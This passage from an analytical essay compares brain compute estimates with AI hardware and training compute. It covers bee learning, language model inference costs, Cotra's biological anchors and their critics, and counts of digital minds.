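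Opteran's figure comes from the company itself, and reading digits is a different task from foraging. But if navigation really fits in a kilobyte, hardware wasn't what limited machines' ability to navigate. Attempts to simulate a 302-neuron worm have failed on much faster machines, which suggests that hardware wasn't the obstacle there either.

The chart can also be read as comparing only hardware, in which case it didn't predict a robot with a bee's abilities in 2001. In Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith likewise makes his estimate for the human brain conditional on having the right software. Read this way, the chart is little help in predicting when an ability will arrive. It could arrive after the year when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of hardware, because the right software might not exist yet, or before it, because a better program might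 need fewer operations.

Piekniewski's own forecast has a related problem, because adding the insect's delay to Kurzweil's date for humans assumes that machines acquire abilities in order of brain size. Language models could write essays and computer programs, which no insect or mouse can do, before anyone had built a machine that convincingly imitated a bee.

### Honeybees against an image classifier

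A fairer test gives an animal and a program the same kind of task and compares their scores and their computing power. Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, made this comparison in 2021 in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, posted under the name guicost. The task was few-shot image classification, in which the learner sees only a few examples of each category.

The bee data came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues with a three-chambered maze. Each bee passed a sample picture at the entrance to the second chamber, then saw four pictures on the back wall of the third, each with a tube beside it. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. During training, only the tube beside the picture identical to the sample led to sugar water, and each bee earned about 80 rewards over three days.

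The researchers then changed the task, without retraining the bees, so that the right answer was a new picture from the same category as the sample. The bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They had scored about the same when the right answer was identical to the sample, so their eyesight may have limited them more than their grasp of the categories. Shor estimates that the bees saw each picture at a resolution of 20 by 20 pixels.

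For the machine, Shor chose a 2019 program by Lee and colleagues that sorted 32-by-32-pixel photographs into five categories after one example of each. It was right 72.8 per cent of the time. Because five categories are harder than four, Shor estimates that the bees' 60 per cent would correspond to about 55 per cent on a five-way task. Shor picked the program because its score, the lowest on the list Shor consulted, was closest to the bees'.

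Shor then estimated the operations each used per picture:

- **Bee:** Carlsmith's costs per neuron and per synapse give about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The mushroom bodies, which handle much of a bee's learning, make up about a third of it, or 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. At five seconds per choice, that is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs.
- **Program:** about 2 × 10⁷ FLOPs.

The bee therefore used about 1,000 times as many operations for a somewhat lower score. This ratio is very uncertain. The five seconds is a guess, and so is the assumption that the mushroom bodies do nothing else in that time. The same calculation gives a ratio of 75 with the low mechanistic estimate for a bee, about 9 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, and about 10 million with the high estimate.

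The comparison also favours the program, which was built for this one task. The bees had learned only to match identical pictures, and their brains also had to guide them through a maze. One commenter suggested that a bee might recognise the right picture and still land elsewhere because it wanted something else, and guessed that a fairer ratio would be about 20. Another objected that most of a program's computing goes into training, which Shor's figures leave out.

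Shor took the result as mild support for using brains to forecast AI, because a factor of 1,000 is comparable to the uncertainty in the brain estimates. But uncertainty that large makes the test easy to pass. The result is better evidence that a program can match one of an animal's skills with far fewer operations than the animal's brain seems to use.

### What one copy of a language model needs

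A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each token, it multiplies and adds once for every active parameter, meaning every learned weight that it uses for that token. Some models use only a fraction of their weights each time. Ignoring the extra work of looking back over a long text, the running cost is:

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

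A model with 100 billion active parameters that generates 50 tokens per second needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is 1 per cent of Carlsmith's middle estimate for a human brain and equal to his low estimate.

| Model | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Share of 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion active parameters, at about the speed of speech | 4 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 0.08% |
| Llama-2 7B (7 billion parameters) | 100 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 0.14% |
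| 100 billion active parameters | 50 | 10¹³ | 1% |
| Llama-3 405B (405 billion parameters) | 100 | 8 × 10¹³ | 8% |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 50 | 10¹⁴ | 10% |

The two Llama rows use Shiller's examples. He gives 8 × 10¹⁴ for the larger model, but his formula gives a tenth of that. Companies don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so the other rows are only illustrations.

Memory bandwidth limits a single copy more than arithmetic does. If each of the 100 billion parameters takes one byte, the chip has to read 100 gigabytes for every token, or 5 × 10¹² bytes per second at 50 tokens per second. Sharma gives a B200's memory bandwidth as about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second. One copy would therefore use about 60 per cent of the chip's bandwidth but only 0.2 per cent of its 8-bit arithmetic. Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many users at once.

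*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports measurements by METR, which tests AI systems. Early in 2026, models could do most tasks that take people seconds, were working through tasks that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a day. By the end of the year, leading models often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. If a model with 100 billion active parameters spent an hour on a job that takes a person eight hours, it would use 3.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs in eight hours, 800 times as many.

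People still do physical work much better than machines, and Shiller expects robots to remain limited in what they can do for most of the next decade. People also learn from far less data. In 2025, Shiller thought the main mental gaps in language models were a lack of agency and of coherence over time, and suspected that these came more from training and design than from a shortage of computing power. Models have since become much better at working as agents.

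If a model finishes a day's programming on 10¹³ FLOP/s, that much computing power is enough for the programming, but not necessarily for everything the programmer's brain does, such as cooking dinner or learning a new job by watching a colleague. Such a model also can't be rated as equivalent to a single fraction of a person, because it is better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

### A lifetime of learning

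These figures for running a model leave out training, during which the model acquires its abilities. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOPs. Cotra (2020) calls this the lifetime anchor in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Carlsmith's full range for the brain would give 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOPs over the same period.

A lifetime of computing is now cheap by the standards of AI companies. A B200 running at 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed does 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so one chip would need 35 years to do that much, and 10,000 chips would need 31 hours. At $9.52 an hour per chip, either option would cost about $2.9 million in rent.

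The largest training runs have probably gone well past this. Alexander estimates that training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOPs, and cites Epoch AI data that imply the computing available for a training run grows 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would use about 10²⁴ FLOPs in 2022 and 2 × 10²⁶ in 2026. The 2026 extrapolation equals about 200 lifetimes of computing at the middle brain estimate and two at the high one.

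The best models of 2022 were less capable than an adult, despite having used about as much computation in training as a person does in growing up. Cotra had expected such a shortfall. GPT-3 read about 300 billion tokens, which would take a person roughly 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Evolution may also give babies useful expectations about faces, objects and language from birth, while a program has to learn them.

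Cotra therefore guessed that, if the lifetime anchor was the right starting point, training would need about 1,000 times that amount, or 10²⁷ FLOPs. She still gave the hypothesis little weight because it implied that companies could probably have trained an economy-changing model for $30 million to $1 billion, and none had done so by 2020. At the growth rate above, the largest training runs would reach 10²⁷ FLOPs in 2027 or 2028.

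### From brain computing power to a date

Cotra's report was the most influential attempt to use an estimate of the brain's computing power to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI, the "TAI" in the report's title, means AI that would change the world economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how many FLOPs it would take to train such a model, then worked out when someone could afford that many.

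Most of the weight went on the assumption that a transformative model would be about the size of a brain and would learn the way current neural networks do. Cotra started from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10¹⁶, because human designs are often less efficient than natural ones. Existing networks have a fairly steady ratio of operations to parameters, which suggested about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The training cost is then:

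training FLOPs = FLOPs per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra calls the seconds per example the horizon, meaning the length of experience it takes to tell whether the model has done well. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word and might be years for running a company. If the model needed one example per parameter, a one-second horizon would give 10¹⁶ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs, and a one-year horizon would give about 10³⁸. Cotra's own medians, based on a more careful rule for the number of examples, run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸.

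| Anchor | What training has to match | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴, raised to 10²⁷ |
| Neural network, with short, medium or long horizons | A brain-sized model that learns as current networks do | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |
| Genome | A model with one parameter per byte of the human genome (7.5 × 10⁸) and a horizon of years | about 10³³ at one example per parameter |
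| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The evolution anchor depends mostly on nematode worms. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of them are alive at any time, each doing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOP/s. All of today's humans together would do slightly less. Multiplying the nematode total by 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

An error in the brain estimate affects the training computation twice in the neural-network anchors. If the brain performs ten times as many operations per second as Cotra assumed, the model needs about ten times as many too, and its extra parameters need about ten times as much data, so training takes about a hundred times as much computation. Still, Cotra named the horizon, which does not depend on the brain's FLOP/s, as the biggest source of uncertainty.

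To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, Cotra combined the anchors and projected trends in spending on training, the price of computing and improvements in algorithms. According to Alexander's earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. When Shor assumed that the model needed only a thousandth of the brain's computing power, as the bee comparison suggested, the median moved from about 2050 to 2035, though Shor advised readers to move their estimate only to 2045.

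### Objections from both directions

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole approach unsound and expected AI sooner. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written partly as an imagined conversation with Moravec, revisits a forecast from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated that the human brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, bringing human-level AI. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

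Yudkowsky argues that the date when a human-level mind can be built depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Charts show only the first of these. He is confident that someone who knew enough could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations than the brain. One reason is that neurons are slow, so a brain has time for only about 100 steps in half a second and must rely on huge numbers of cells working side by side. A chip can do a billion steps one after another, which lets it do some tasks with far fewer operations.

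Moravec's failed prediction is good evidence that hardware alone isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that his brain figure was wrong, because researchers in 2008 could hardly spend years trying out AI programs on the world's fastest supercomputer. Yudkowsky's argument that a mind could run on less computing power doesn't let us estimate how much less, or when anyone will know how to build one.

In a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph later criticized how Cotra estimated the allowance for human designs being worse than natural ones. Cotra had based it on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so they would have given much the same allowance 20 years earlier or later. If so, the model had no good way of measuring how close programmers had come to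 using computing power as well as a brain does.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argued for later dates. They defined transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated the brain's computing power at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and gave a 16 per cent chance that AGI would cost under $25 an hour to run. They multiplied this by nine other probabilities, including those for better algorithms, cheap robots and the absence of a major war, and got a 0.4 per cent chance of transformative AGI by 2043.

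The paper's brain figure is at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's middle estimate, and the running cost differs accordingly. At $9.52 an hour for a B200, $25 now rents about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 8 bits for an hour. A machine that needed 10²⁰ FLOP/s would cost about $210,000 an hour, while one that needed 10¹⁵ would cost about $2. Judging by language models, much useful work seems to take far less than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, although no language model yet meets the paper's definition of AGI.

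Their answer would be low whatever brain figure they used. Even if they had been certain of the $25 target, the total would have been only 2.5 per cent. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say that each one already assumes success in the earlier steps. The result is only as reliable as those judgements. Someone who thinks cheap AGI would speed up robotics and chip production would raise several of the later probabilities together.

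### How the forecast looks in 2026

In his retrospective, Alexander finds that Cotra predicted spending and chip prices fairly well but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. He draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of a later version of Cotra's model with real data. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the measured rate was about 200 per cent. With growth in hardware and spending included, effective computing power grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

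Cotra relied mainly on a study of how much the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell each year. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks, where there was more room for improvement. Cotra had said that she researched this part of the model least. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist pointed out the same weakness at the time, though his main complaint was that the model depended on computing continuing to get cheaper.

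With the measured growth rates, the model gives AGI in about 2030. That date makes the method look better than the original one did, but it doesn't test the brain estimate, because we can't check how much computing AGI takes until it exists. Alexander also found that the date hardly changes if he keeps only the anchor he considers most plausible, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days. He isn't sure whether the average of all the anchors came close to that one through good judgement or luck.

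Fast algorithmic progress is also a problem for any chart with fixed animal labels, because it changes how much hardware is needed to do the tasks a brain does. If the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year, it falls by a factor of about 240 in five years, which is more than the difference between Carlsmith's middle and high estimates for the brain. Shiller notes that small models have improved over time, so the FLOP/s needed to run a model with a given level of ability have also been falling.

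Some newer forecasts predict when AI will gain a particular ability, without comparing chips with brains. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks predictions of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. Three *AI 2027* forecasters moved their predicted dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs back earlier in early 2026.

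### Counting digital minds in brain-equivalents

Researchers also use estimates of the brain's computing power to calculate how many minds the world's computers could run. Sharma estimates that data centres in 2024 had between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s available for machine learning. Dividing by 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain gives between 18,000 and 11 million brain-equivalents, though Sharma gives the low end as 100,000. Sharma treats these figures as upper limits on physical capacity, not as counts of minds.

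Shiller does want to count minds, or at least AI systems that people might regard as having moral claims. He defines a digital mind by traits that others can observe, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether it is conscious. In his moderate scenario, the world has 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP/s of AI computing in 2030. If 0.01 per cent of that ran digital minds, their number would depend on the benchmark:

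| Benchmark for one mind | FLOP/s | Minds in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human brain | 10¹⁵ | 62,000 |
| Parts of the human brain that Shiller thinks matter for a mind | 10¹⁴ | 620,000 |
| Llama-2 7B at 100 tokens per second | 1.4 × 10¹² | 44 million |
| Mouse brain, scaled by number of neurons | 10¹² | 62 million |

The mouse figure comes from Shiller's text. His summary of benchmarks gives 7 × 10¹³ instead, which would cut the number of mouse-sized minds to fewer than a million.

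These totals all assume that chips run at their peak speed, that memory is not a limit, and that computing power divides neatly into one share per mind. Shiller points out that the same hardware could run a single very complicated mind or a vast number of simple ones. He thinks consumer demand is more likely than computing power to limit the number of digital minds. His other estimate, based on possible uses such as virtual friends and assistants, has a median of 4.8 million digital minds in 2030. That is 77 times the number from the whole-brain benchmark and about a ninth of the number from the small language model.
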